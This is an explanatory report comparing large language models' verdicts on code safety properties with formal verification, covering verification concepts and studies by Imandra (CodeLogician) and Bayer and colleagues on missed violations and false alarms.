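# Where large language models misjudge whether a safety property holds in code, compared with formal verification

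## What it means for a property to hold, and the two ways to be wrong about it

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to determine whether a program has a stated property in every possible execution. An execution is one run of the program, with particular inputs and, where several processes run at once, a particular order of their steps. Engineers use formal verification where a fault would do serious damage, such as in operating-system drivers or programs that hold money on a blockchain. It requires special tools, and someone has to write the property in a notation the tools accept.

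Instead of formally verifying code, a programmer can paste it into a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask in plain English whether the property holds. The model gives a verdict with an explanation in seconds or minutes, but the way it works does not guarantee that the verdict is right. Several research groups have therefore compared models' verdicts with formal proofs, with inputs that break the property, and with the known answers of verification benchmarks. Understanding their error counts requires a clear idea of what it means for a property to hold, which a small example can show.

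### One function, one property

The programmer of this C function wants it to set the first `n` entries of an eight-entry array to zero:

```c
int table[8];

void clear_first(unsigned int n)
{
    unsigned int i = 0;
    if (n > 8)
        return;
    while (i <= n) {
        table[i] = 0;
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

C numbers the entries of `table` 0 to 7 but does not prevent a write to `table[8]`, which lands in whatever memory follows the array. The property to check is that every write to `table` stays within entries 0 to 7.

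When `n` is 3, the loop runs for `i` = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and clears four entries. That is one more than the caller wanted, so the function is wrong, but the property holds because all four writes fall inside the array. When `n` is 7, the last write goes to entry 7, which is still inside the array. When `n` is 8, the first test does not trigger, so the loop runs until `i` is 8 and the ninth write falls outside the array. When `n` is 9 or more, the function returns at once. Of the 4,294,967,296 values that a 32-bit `n` can take, only 8 violates the property.

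That value is a counterexample, a concrete input or execution that breaks the property. A single counterexample shows that the property does not hold, even if every other input is safe, and anyone can check it by following the steps. The ninth write violates the property even if the program does not crash, as may happen when the neighbouring memory holds nothing important.

Deleting the equals sign in the loop condition repairs the function. The condition becomes `i < n`, and a short proof covers every input. Execution reaches the loop only if `n` is at most 8, and nothing in the loop changes `n`. Each write comes directly after the test `i < n` succeeds, so `i` is at most 7 at every write. Because `i` is unsigned, it also cannot be below 0.

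One failing execution refutes a property, while a proof has to account for every execution. A tester could run this function on all four billion possible values of its input, but a function with two such inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion runs a second. Exhaustive testing is also ruled out when several processes run at once, because their steps can occur in too many different orders, as Lamport (1977) pointed out in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A reviewer, human or machine, who tries only `n` = 3, `n` = 7 and `n` = 100 on the faulty function will see correct results but has no grounds for the verdict "holds".

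### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A verifier avoids the enumeration by reasoning about many inputs at once. One common technique is symbolic execution, which, as Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, explain, treats the inputs as unknowns and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. In the example, `n` stands for any value. Past the first test, the path carries the condition that `n` is at most 8. Entering the loop body adds the loop condition. The write breaks the property if `i` is 8 or more. The verifier then has to find out whether all these conditions can be true together:

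```
faulty:    n <= 8    i <= n    i >= 8     possible, with n = 8 and i = 8
repaired:  n <= 8    i <  n    i >= 8     impossible
```

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does this last step. This program decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. If they can, the solver returns values that satisfy them, here the counterexample found by hand above. If they cannot, no input leads to a bad write at that point.

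Verifiers for other languages work in much the same way. Solidity is the main language for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) describes two tools for it. SolCMC, which ships with the Solidity compiler, reads the property from assertions inside the contract. The Certora Prover, a commercial auditing tool, reads it from a separate file. Both translate the program and property into logical constraints and pass them to a solver. They check only the formal statement of the property, called the specification, and have no access to what its author meant.

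Loops are difficult because a bounded checker follows them for only a fixed number of passes. With a limit of eight, it would examine `i` = 0 to 7 in the faulty function and miss the bad write in the ninth pass. Its result would mean "no violation within eight passes", which is weaker than "holds" unless the tool also shows that no execution reaches a ninth pass.

Unbounded checking needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the execution. For the repaired function, "`n` is at most 8" at the top of the loop is enough. Lamport built a general method on this idea, extending one that Robert Floyd had devised for single processes. The prover attaches an assertion to each point of the program's flowchart, shows that the assertions hold at the start, and shows that if they hold before a step, they still hold after it. In Lamport's worked example, one process puts messages into a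 buffer and another takes them out, and the assertions imply that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. With two processes, the prover must also show that no step of one process falsifies an assertion about the other.

Finding an invariant strong enough to prove a property is harder for a machine than checking one. Bartoletti and colleagues had to supply some invariants by hand before Certora could verify properties that were true.

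### "Unknown" and soundness

Many verification attempts end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The best public record of how often this happens comes from SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, which runs automatic verifiers on a public collection of tasks, each with a program, a property and the expected verdict. Because the verdicts are included, researchers also use the collection to test language models. Two of the main studies of C code draw on the 2025 edition. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) counts 33,353 C tasks in that edition.

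In SV-COMP 2026, each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks. It gave the right verdict on another 736, but no independent checker confirmed the witness, the machine-readable evidence that the rules required with the verdict. It returned ten wrong verdicts. Nearly all the remaining tasks, more than half of the total, ended without a usable verdict.

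Faster computers would shrink that remainder but could not remove it in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program halts. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* that these properties include memory safety and whether execution can reach a given line. Any automatic tool must therefore run forever, give up or be wrong on some programs. In practice, tools run into trouble well before this limit, because the number of states to consider multiplies with every variable, and constraints that multiply unknowns together can be too hard for a solver.

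A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that can be violated. A sound verifier may still report violations of properties that hold, and it may reach few verdicts. Even a tool that returned "unknown" on every program would be sound. Designers usually aim for soundness by over-approximation, in which the tool reasons about a set of behaviours that includes every real one and possibly some that cannot occur. If nothing in this set violates the property, no real behaviour does, but a reported violation may belong to an impossible behaviour. Bartoletti and colleagues had this problem with Certora, which sometimes assumed that a contract could call itself although the code excluded it, and they had to add assumptions to the specification to remove the spurious case. Real tools are also unsound in places, so a formal verdict of "holds" can be wrong. Still, a sound method gives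 a reason to trust "holds" that does not depend on the tool's past record, whereas the only reason to trust a language model's bare verdict is the model's past record.

### Safety, liveness and termination

The array property is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Lamport introduced the term for programs in 1977, along with its counterpart, the liveness property, a requirement that something does happen. Lamport later recalled needing broader versions of two properties that Floyd had proved about single-process programs, because multiprocess algorithms often run indefinitely by design. Floyd's properties were partial correctness, meaning that a program started on proper input cannot stop with a wrong result, and termination, meaning that it does stop.

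Formally, safety and liveness properties differ in how an execution can violate them. An execution violates a safety property when the bad event occurs after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. In the faulty function, the bad event is the ninth write. No finite number of steps can violate a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later.

Removing the line `i = i + 1` from the repaired function leaves the safety property intact, but the function never finishes for any `n` from 1 to 8. The loop writes to `table[0]` forever, and every write falls inside the array. Running it for a million passes does not by itself prove that it never finishes. A convincing counterexample to termination has to show that the execution repeats, as it does here, because each pass ends with the same values it began with. An invariant was enough to prove the array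 property, but a proof of termination has to rule out every infinite path, typically by naming a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink forever. With the missing line restored, `n - i` is such a quantity.

Strictly, then, termination is a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because "finishes within 50 milliseconds" fails at an identifiable moment. This report covers termination anyway because anyone who deploys code relies on it. Sultan and colleagues note that a program that fails to terminate may consume resources without limit, stop responding, or bring down the system around it. This report therefore uses "safety property" loosely for any guarantee that people who deploy code rely on, and marks termination as the exception where it comes up.

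SV-COMP tests termination alongside five other properties of C programs. The others are

- that execution never reaches a designated error function;
- memory safety, which requires every pointer access and every release of memory to be valid and forbids the program to lose track of memory it has reserved;
- memory cleanup, the release of all reserved memory before the program ends;
- the absence of overflow in signed integers, that is, of results too large or too small for their type;
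- the absence of data races, in which two processes touch the same memory at once, at least one of them writing, without coordination.

The array example falls under memory safety. Bayer and colleagues test models on five of the six properties and tell the model to ignore every fault except the one being checked. By that standard, a function that clears four entries when the caller wanted three is memory safe.

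### Missed violations and false alarms

A verdict on `clear_first` can be wrong in two ways. A verdict of "holds" on the faulty version, where the property can be violated, is a missed violation. A verdict of "violated" on the repaired version, where the property holds, is a false alarm. SV-COMP's scoring penalises missed violations more heavily.

Each error needs its own rate, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. The rate of missed violations is the share of properties that can be violated but are judged "holds", and the rate of false alarms is the share of properties that hold but are judged "violated". In the SV-COMP material from which Bayer and colleagues drew their tasks, the property holds about 80% of the time, so a model that always answered "holds" would be about 80% accurate and miss every violation.

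"Unknown" is neither kind of error, although studies differ in how they treat it. Bayer and colleagues count a response as incorrect if it breaks off or contains no readable verdict. Some of the responses they count as incorrect on safe programs may therefore be missing answers rather than false alarms.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which answer a paper treats as positive. Bartoletti and colleagues treat "the property holds" as the positive answer, so their false positive is a violated property that the tool or model reports as true. Bayer and colleagues treat finding a fault as positive, so their false positive is a safe program that the model reports as faulty. Bartoletti and colleagues praise a low rate of false positives as a desirable soundness property, which a reader used to the other convention would take as praise for raising few needless alarms. The rest of this report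 calls the first error a missed violation and the second a false alarm, whatever the original label.

| Source | Missed violation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoletti and colleagues (Solidity) | false positive | false negative |
| Bayer and colleagues (C, five properties) | false negative | false positive |
| Sultan and colleagues (C, termination) | false negative | false positive |
| Beyer and Strejček (SV-COMP) | wrong proof | false alarm |

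Identifying either error also requires a ground truth, the answer taken as correct. It can come from a proof, a counterexample, a competition's label or an expert's analysis, and these sources are not equally trustworthy. SV-COMP lets participating teams inspect the results and challenge a task before the scores become final, which means that many specialists with a stake in the outcome have examined its labels. Bartoletti and colleagues worked out the answers for their three simpler contracts by hand. For the two most complex ones, they also wrote runnable attacks for the properties that fail, and they dropped the tasks they were still unsure about.

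## Fifty models of real-world systems: proven properties that language models called violable

In *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), the software company Imandra asked five language models three questions about each of 50 Python programs. It compared the replies with answers derived from ImandraX, a proof engine that it develops and sells, whereas Bartoletti and colleagues worked largely by hand. The paper came out in January 2026 and was revised in February.

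The language models averaged 0.635 out of 1 for reaching the right conclusion on questions such as whether a safety property can be violated. Lin and colleagues describe three wrong final verdicts, each saying that a property could be violated when ImandraX had proved that it held. How reliable these results are depends on how Imandra scored the replies and where its reference answers came from.

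### From Python to a proof

ImandraX reads programs in the Imandra Modeling Language (IML), not Python. IML is a subset of the programming language OCaml in which a function cannot change anything outside itself. CodeLogician, the system that gives the paper its title, uses a language model to translate the Python into IML, a step called autoformalization. Loops become functions that call themselves. A program that overwrites its variables becomes a function that takes in the old state and returns the new one. Where the Python calls an outside library, the translation can contain an "opaque" function, which has a type but no code, and explicit assumptions about how it behaves. If ImandraX rejects the translation, for example because a definition is missing, the language model revises it.

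To check a property, CodeLogician writes it as a verification goal, a function that returns true or false for each input. ImandraX then searches for a proof or a counterexample. In one example from finance, the goal is that if a trading venue ranks one order above a second and the second above a third, it also ranks the first above the third. ImandraX found three orders that break this requirement under one real venue's rules.

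Checking one property doesn't show what else the program can do. ImandraX can show this by region decomposition, which divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions so that the program follows a single rule within each. For each region, ImandraX gives the conditions an input must meet to fall there, a formula for the result, and sample inputs. According to Imandra's documentation, the regions normally do not overlap and together cover every input.

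Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a discount rule for orders in whole amounts, which has four regions:

| Customer | Order amount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 101 or more | 20 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |

A tester who takes one sample from each region covers every kind of behaviour the rule has.

The number of regions depends on ImandraX's settings, which matters for one of the scores below. One option merges regions with identical results. It would reduce the four regions here to three, because two of them give the same discount of 10. Another option treats a helper function as a single unit and ignores its branches. An example in Imandra's introduction to the engine compares two transactions, partly by date. The example has more than a dozen regions if ImandraX examines every way two dates can differ,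 and two if it does not.

### Fifty programs and seven scores

Imandra built the 50 programs as simplified models of systems in real use. Each is a state machine, a program that keeps track of its current state and updates it step by step according to fixed rules. The subjects include

- the safety system of a nuclear reactor;
- the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on how to encrypt their connection;
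- a warehouse that assigns tasks to robots;
- a trader who quotes prices for options;
- the routing of traffic between internet networks;
- computer-game characters who find their way around obstacles.

Many of the programs contain patterns that are easy to misread. In some, a special condition overrides the normal rule except in certain subcases. Others have "dead zones" between whole-number thresholds. For example, if one rule covers readings up to 79 and the next begins at 81, a reading of 80 matches neither, and the resulting behaviour may not be what the programmer intended.

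The three questions about each program are typically how many distinct scenarios it has, under what conditions something happens, and whether a safety or correctness property can be violated. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok Code Fast 1 gave 750 answers in total, working from the source code alone. Four other language models then graded each answer by comparing it with CodeLogician's.

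The measure closest to a verdict is direction accuracy, which concerns whether an answer reaches the right conclusion. The judges graded it on this scale:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Correct conclusion with sound reasoning |
| 0.75 | Correct conclusion with flawed or incomplete reasoning |
| 0.5 | Partly correct |
| 0.25 | Wrong conclusion, but with some relevant factors identified |
| 0.0 | Completely wrong |

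The other six measures cover different parts of understanding a program. These are the means over all five models:

| Measure | What earns a high score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow understanding | Following branches, overrides and early exits correctly | 0.746 |
| Decision boundary clarity | Finding the exact conditions at which behaviour changes | 0.695 |
| Direction accuracy | Reaching the right conclusion by sound reasoning | 0.635 |
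| Outcome precision | Giving exact thresholds instead of descriptions such as "high" | 0.613 |
| Edge case detection | Finding the rare or unexpected cases | 0.597 |
| Coverage completeness | Finding all the scenarios | 0.490 |
| State space estimation accuracy | Coming close to ImandraX's count of scenarios | 0.186 |

The models were best at reading branches visible in the code and worst at working out how many situations arise when conditions combine. Judging whether a property holds can require either skill.

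### Three false alarms

ImandraX proved that a privacy property always holds in a data protection program, but a language model concluded that the property could be violated. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the model misreading how boundary conditions carry through the program's compliance checks. ImandraX also proved a sensor reliability property in an autonomous driving program, but a model claimed that the property would fail under specific conditions. The paper does not name the model in either case.

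After these two cases, Lin and colleagues warn about "discovering critical vulnerabilities only after incidents occur". That danger comes from missed violations, but both cases are false alarms. Someone who believed either verdict would have delayed or altered a program that already had the property and so lacked the kind of vulnerability the model described. That can waste time and effort, and a needless repair can introduce a fault. The paper describes no case in which a model misclassified a violable property as safe.

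The third false alarm comes from an appendix that follows one program, the Transportation Risk Manager, through all its questions. The program decides whether to approve a route by truck, rail, air or sea, given the cargo, the weather and the political situation. It also decides whether to activate emergency routing, which it does when at least three of these four conditions are true:

```
cargo_value   > 100000
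time_critical < 24
route_cost    < 1000
route_time    < 72
```

Under this property, an approved air route always gets emergency routing if its cargo is worth more than 100,000 and `time_critical` is below 24. These two requirements make the first two conditions true, so the property holds if at least one of the others is also always true. The cost condition can fail because storms and wars multiply the price of a flight, but the time condition is always true for air transport. A flight has a base time of 8 hours, and the program multiplies this by at most 3, so the longest route time is 24 hours, which is below 72. Three conditions are therefore always true, and the property holds.

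GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the right verdict. Grok Code Fast 1 answered that the property can fail. It correctly pointed out that a route cost of exactly 1,000 makes the cost condition false, and concluded that only two conditions would remain. It had overlooked that the time condition is always true for air. Claude Opus 4.5 began with the same wrong verdict and gave the example of a flight through a storm into a war zone, which costs 500 × 3 × 4 = 6,000. It then calculated that the maximum flight time was below 72 hours and changed its answer. The paper does not report what Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered.

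Running Opus's example through the program would have exposed the false alarm. Suppose that the flight carries standard cargo worth 200,000 and that `time_critical` is 12. The program approves the route, the cost condition fails, and the other three conditions are true, so emergency routing comes on. Both models had found a real weakness in one condition but had not checked whether another compensated for it. The weakness can be found by reading one line of code, but proving that the property still holds requires a bound on the flight time, which the code doesn't state and which has to be calculated by multiplying two numbers.

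Another question about the same program asks whether it can ever reject air transport for standard cargo, which would violate the property that it never does. Region decomposition found exactly two ways this can happen: a hurricane combined with a war zone, and a hurricane combined with sanctions. All five models found both, but they only had to read the two conditions, which the code states outright.

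A violation caused by two features interacting would be a harder test. One of the paper's case studies has such a violation, in a program based on the London Stock Exchange's guide to its trading system. Under the guide, an order set to expire during an auction must stay valid until the exchange has matched the auction's orders, a step called uncrossing. The program therefore delays the expiry until one clock tick after the scheduled uncrossing. But a separate feature postpones the uncrossing when certain orders remain, so the order can expire before the uncrossing happens.

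ImandraX checked whether the expiry and the uncrossing can ever happen on the same tick and found a counterexample. The clock stands at 2699, the uncrossing and the expiry are both due at 2700, and the postponement lasts one tick. At 2701 the program removes the order, then carries out the uncrossing that the order was entitled to take part in. Each feature works on its own, so a reviewer considering them one at a time could easily conclude that the property holds. A postponement of two ticks would be worse, because the order would expire a full tick before the uncrossing. That would break the exchange's rule without violating the property ImandraX checked, which covers only events on the same tick. Lin and colleagues do not report testing the language models on this program, so the case provides no evidence of how often the models miss such violations.

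### What a mean of 0.635 measures

The grading scale gives partial credit, so the mean of 0.635 is not the share of correct conclusions and is compatible with a wide range of error rates. If every right conclusion had earned 1 and every wrong one 0.25, about 49% of the conclusions would have been wrong. If every wrong conclusion had earned 0 instead, the figure would be about 37%. The mean would also be 0.635 if 54% of the answers had earned 0.75 and the rest 0.5, in which case no answer would have been graded as simply wrong. The three false alarms show that the error rate was above zero.

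The partial credit is misleading for someone who has to act on the verdict. By the published scale, Grok's answer about emergency routing should earn 0.25, because it reached the wrong conclusion but discussed relevant conditions. A user who relied on it would be no better off than with an answer that earned 0. Direction accuracy also covers answers other than verdicts on safety properties. The rubric applies "particularly" to yes-or-no questions, and the judges omitted a measure wherever it did not fit the question, but the paper does not report how many answers of each kind went into the mean.

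The judges also add uncertainty. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4 Fast, from the same four companies as the models under test. Each scored every answer independently, and Lin and colleagues averaged the four scores to reduce the bias of any single judge. Averaging does not remove a bias that all four share, such as a tendency to give higher scores to answers that sound precise. The paper reports no comparison with human graders. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading varies, and they plan to add checks based on test cases from region decomposition, which would not depend on a judge's judgment.

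A verdict of "holds" or "violated" hardly needs a judge, because it can be compared directly with the proof result. Imandra's public repository for the study, *code-logic-bench*, has a folder for each program with the Python code, the translation, the three questions, both sets of answers and the scores. Neither the repository's front page nor the paper gives the number of wrong verdicts in either direction. To count them, someone would have to go through the property questions, note whether ImandraX proved or refuted each property, and compare that with each model's final answer. With one such question per program, there would be 250 verdicts to compare.

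The count would also need to include how many of the properties hold. If most of the 50 programs satisfy their properties, false alarms would outnumber missed violations even for a model equally prone to both. The three false alarms show that capable models make this error, but not that it is more common than missing a violation, especially since Lin and colleagues chose which cases to describe.

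### The answer key and the gap of 41 to 47 points

Language models alone scored 41 to 47 percentage points lower than language models with CodeLogician, which is the study's best-known result. The models alone averaged between 0.53 and 0.60 across the seven measures, while those with CodeLogician scored 1.0. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score without CodeLogician, at 0.601, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.589.

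CodeLogician got a perfect score because its own answers were the reference answers, so it would have received full marks even if some were wrong. The gap shows how far the models' answers were from CodeLogician's, and it reflects a difference in accuracy only to the extent that CodeLogician was right. A fair comparison would grade both conditions against a third source, such as human experts or a different verifier.

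There is good reason to trust ImandraX's part of the process, but language models handle the steps before and after it. One translates the Python into a form ImandraX can analyze, and one writes the answer from ImandraX's results. An error in either step could end up in the answer key, and a model that gave the right answer from the Python alone would then lose marks.

The scenario counts widen the gap for a different reason. For one question about the Transportation Risk Manager, the models had to count the distinct routing scenarios for sea transport under political tensions, sanctions or war. Region decomposition produced 117. Grok Code Fast 1 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 15, the number of combinations of three political situations and five kinds of weather. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14. Gemini 3 Pro also included the four types of cargo and answered 60, while GPT-5.2 counted only the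 political situations and answered 3.

All five overlooked that numerical thresholds divide these combinations further. For example, with hazardous cargo in clear weather under sanctions, a tight deadline leads to emergency routing if the cargo is worth 100,001 but not if it is worth 100,000. A tester who planned for 15 scenarios would probably miss this difference in behaviour. But the question as Lin and colleagues print it does not define a scenario, and ImandraX's own count changes with its settings. Counting combinations of weather, cargo and politics answers a different question from counting regions.

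The scoring formula then makes almost any miss expensive. If *d* is the difference between a model's count and ImandraX's, the score is

```
score = 1 / (1 + log2(d + 1))
```

An exact count earns 1, and a count that is off by one earns 0.5. Gemini's answer of 60, which is off by a factor of 2, earns about 0.15, while GPT-5.2's answer of 3, which is off by a factor of 39, earns about 0.13. A count of 980 where ImandraX finds 1,000 would earn about 0.19, roughly the five models' mean. Lin and colleagues say they used a logarithm to penalize errors of several orders of magnitude, but the formula uses the absolute difference and ignores the size of the true number. The unweighted average of the seven means is 0.57. Without the scenario counts it rises to 0.63, which narrows the gap by about six points.

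### Whether the proof applies to the Python

A proof by ImandraX covers the IML translation, and it applies to the Python program only if the two behave alike in every way that matters to the property. Lin and colleagues aim for translations that produce the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, at a chosen level of detail. They recommend reading through the list of regions to look for behaviour that the Python should not have. This can reveal mismatches, but it does not prove that the translation is faithful.

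Imandra and Python can handle numbers differently. Imandra's documentation describes a language with exact arithmetic on integers and fractions of any size. Python rounds ordinary decimal numbers, so `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. A property that holds for exact numbers can therefore fail in the running program. CodeLogician can detect this problem. In one of the paper's case studies, it analyzed a netting engine, a program that reduces what a group of traders owe one another to a single balance for each, and identified rounding as the reason the balances might not add up to exactly zero.

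In the same case study, CodeLogician also reported that the netting engine accepts negative payments, giving as a counterexample a trade of −10,834 in which the payer and the receiver have the same blank name. The Python program in the paper's appendix rejects that trade, because it raises an error if the amount is negative or if the payer and the receiver are the same. Lin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The appendix may contain a partly corrected version of the program, or the translation of the Python program may have left out the checks. If the translation left them out, the formal verdict of "violated" would be a false alarm about the Python program.

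None of this undermines the verdict on emergency routing, because the proof is short enough to check by hand from the numbers in the paper and doesn't depend on rounding or the number of regions. The privacy and sensor properties are less certain, because the paper prints neither the programs nor the proofs. To confirm that these verdicts were false alarms, a reader would have to find both programs in the repository and compare the translations with the Python.

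Imandra has a commercial interest in the outcome. All eight authors list the company as their affiliation, and it chose the programs, the questions, the measures and the source of the reference answers. Imandra sells access to ImandraX and CodeLogician in plans from $25 to $799 a month and advertises the gap of 41 to 47 points on its website. It has published the data and scripts, so outsiders can check the work.

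Lin and colleagues call the models' limits "fundamental to current LLM architectures", which goes further than their data. The experiment tested five models from 2025 that worked from source code alone. Two gave the right verdict on emergency routing immediately, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached it by ordinary arithmetic. This supports their narrower claim that such reasoning is unreliable because one model corrects itself and another does not. By May 2026, Imandra's product page listed overall scores of 64.9% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, 61.7% for Opus 4.5, and 100% for a language model with CodeLogician. The paper had given Opus 4.5 a slightly lower score.

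## Five hundred C programs: violations that language models called safe

Lin and colleagues did not publish counts of missed violations or false alarms, but Bayer and colleagues, a team from Cambridge and Amazon, did. In a study published in May 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they gave 14 language models 500 verification tasks from SV-COMP. The property held in half of the tasks and could be violated in the other half. In one complete run, the models missed a violation 1,069 times and raised a false alarm 148 times.

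### Choosing programs with settled answers

The team first tested the models on about 1,000 small C files from the test collection of CBMC, a bounded checker for C, using CBMC's verdicts as the ground truth. Some of the models' apparent errors were faults in the questions, because the right answer depended on the compiler, on how one reads the C standard, or on settings that CBMC received and the models did not. Removing the doubtful files left 179. Every model scored between 79% and 89% on those, which was too narrow a range to tell the models apart.

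SV-COMP's tasks are harder and their answers more settled. Beyer and Strejček report that 62 verifiers ran on the collection in 2025, and the organisers void any task that a team successfully challenges. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* says the competition avoids tasks that are new to the teams, because the C language leaves many points open and everyone has to agree on what a program means.

Bayer and colleagues discarded tasks with known specification mistakes and tasks that spread over several files. They took 100 tasks for each of five properties: memory safety, signed overflow, termination, data races, and reachability of the error function. Each property holds in 50 of its 100 tasks. The 500 tasks use 488 different programs, from 8 to 398 lines long, with a median of 56.

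The prompt contained a definition of the property, the sizes of integers and pointers on the target machine, and the program with its comments removed. It asked the model to work through the code step by step and end with one of two fixed phrases, meaning "holds" or "violated", with no option for "unknown". It also asked the model to "verify that this code would run correctly", which may have encouraged it to answer "holds". Each model did every task four times, with any optional extended reasoning switched off.

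Some models' training data may have included these tasks. Bayer and colleagues did not test for this. They consider it unlikely that the training data contained the verdicts alongside the programs, but SV-COMP's public repository holds both. SV-COMP forbids verifiers from recognising a task by its name or identifiers and allows its organisers to rename identifiers in the code. At least one program in the language-model benchmark still contains its original file name. If any model recalled answers, its scores overstate how well it would judge new code.

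### Fourteen models, two accuracies

All 14 models were more accurate when the property held than when it could be violated. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for nine of them, first on all programs and then on those of 101 to 400 lines.

| Model | Holds, all | Violated, all | Holds, long | Violated, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 84.9 |
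| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 97.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 92.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.8 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 | 97.4 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8 | 50.2 | 98.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 49.4 | 89.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 | 96.4 | 16.1 |

The 14 models' accuracy differs by at most 14 percentage points on properties that hold, but ranges from 38.7% to 92.0% on violated properties. Size does not explain the difference. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), found half of the violations, while GPT-OSS 20B, with about 20 billion, found 84%.

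Which of those two models has the higher overall accuracy depends on the share of tasks that contain violations. On the balanced benchmark, GPT-OSS 20B is about 84% accurate and Mistral Large 3 about 74%. If the property held in 80% of the tasks, as it does in the SV-COMP material before balancing, the same error rates would give GPT-OSS 20B about 85% and Mistral about 88%, even though Mistral would still miss half of the violations.

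Verification tools are expected to show the opposite pattern. SV-COMP awards two points for a correct "holds" and one for a correct "violated", because its organisers expect finding an error to be easier than proving that none exists. A verifier must construct a proof before answering "holds", whereas "holds" is the easier answer for a language model because it can give it after merely failing to find a fault.

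The competition deducts 32 points for a missed violation and 16 for a false alarm. If the 500 tasks were scored this way, with every unreadable answer counted as wrong and no witness required, Claude Opus 4.7 would score about 14 of a possible 750 points. One more missed violation would put it below zero. The other 13 models would have negative totals, worse than the zero a program would get by always answering "unknown". The comparison is a little unfair to the models because, unlike a verifier, they could not decline to answer.

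The gap widened with program length. Qwen3-8B found 80.8% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Most models stayed about as accurate on long programs whose property holds, so a test without violated programs would have missed the decline. Mistral Large 3 answered "violated" for so few long programs of either kind that its verdicts were almost uninformative. About 47% of the long programs it called safe could violate the property, compared with about 50% if it had called every long program safe.

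The published percentages imply that the long programs include only 48 tasks with a violated property, about ten for each kind of property, so the figures for single properties are rough. Long programs in SV-COMP may also differ from short ones in other ways, such as what they do or where they come from. Even the longest program in the benchmark, at 398 lines, is short compared with deployed software.

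### Differences between properties

Pooling the verdicts of all 14 models in a single run gives about 700 answers on each side for every property:

| Property | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 273 (39%) | 20 (3%) |
| Reachability | 241 (34%) | 26 (4%) |
| Overflow | 214 (31%) | 45 (6%) |
| Data races | 205 (29%) | 26 (4%) |
| Termination | 136 (19%) | 31 (4%) |

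The weaker models did worst on memory safety. Qwen3-8B found 19% of those violations, but 78.5% of the programs that can run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on reachability, finding 67.5% of the violations.

The same model can also err towards false alarms on one property and missed violations on another. Claude Opus 4.7 found every overflow in all four runs but gave a wrong or unreadable answer on 6.5% of the programs without one. On memory safety, it made no mistakes on safe programs but missed 14.5% of the violations. GPT-OSS 120B recognised every non-terminating program but was right on only 76.5% of the terminating programs and 58.3% of the long terminating ones. Someone who had tested this model only on termination would expect false alarms and be unprepared for its results on reachability, where it missed 16% of the violations.

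The overall ratio of seven missed violations to one false alarm depends on which models were tested. Judging by average accuracies, the six models weakest at finding violations account for about three quarters of the misses. The ratio is closer to five to one for Claude Opus 4.7, and both GPT-OSS models make the two errors about equally often. A strong tilt towards answering "holds" is therefore common among these models but not universal.

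### How the models went wrong

To find out why the verdicts were wrong, Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort all 1,217 into categories and reviewed a subset by hand. Opus was one of the 14 models under test, so it also classified its own mistakes. It relied on the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts, so the share of errors in each category is best read as a description of the explanations.

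| Explanation given with a missed violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the input or path that breaks the property | 44% |
| Describes the fault, then dismisses it | 27% |
| Contains a mistake in arithmetic or in following the code | 19% |
| Shows that the property can hold, not that it always does | 8% |
| Is too superficial to classify further | 1% |

The first category covers 68% of the missed memory-safety violations. The models typically traced an ordinary run of the program and did not look for an input that would trigger a violation. The reviewer who tries `clear_first` with 3, 7 and 100 makes the same mistake.

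Mistakes in following the code were most common for reachability. In one 12-line program, a function calls itself with a smaller number until the number drops below 3, and the line after that call triggers the error. Ministral 3 8B answered that execution never reaches the error because the recursion stops. But when the innermost call returns, the call before it resumes at the next line, which triggers the error.

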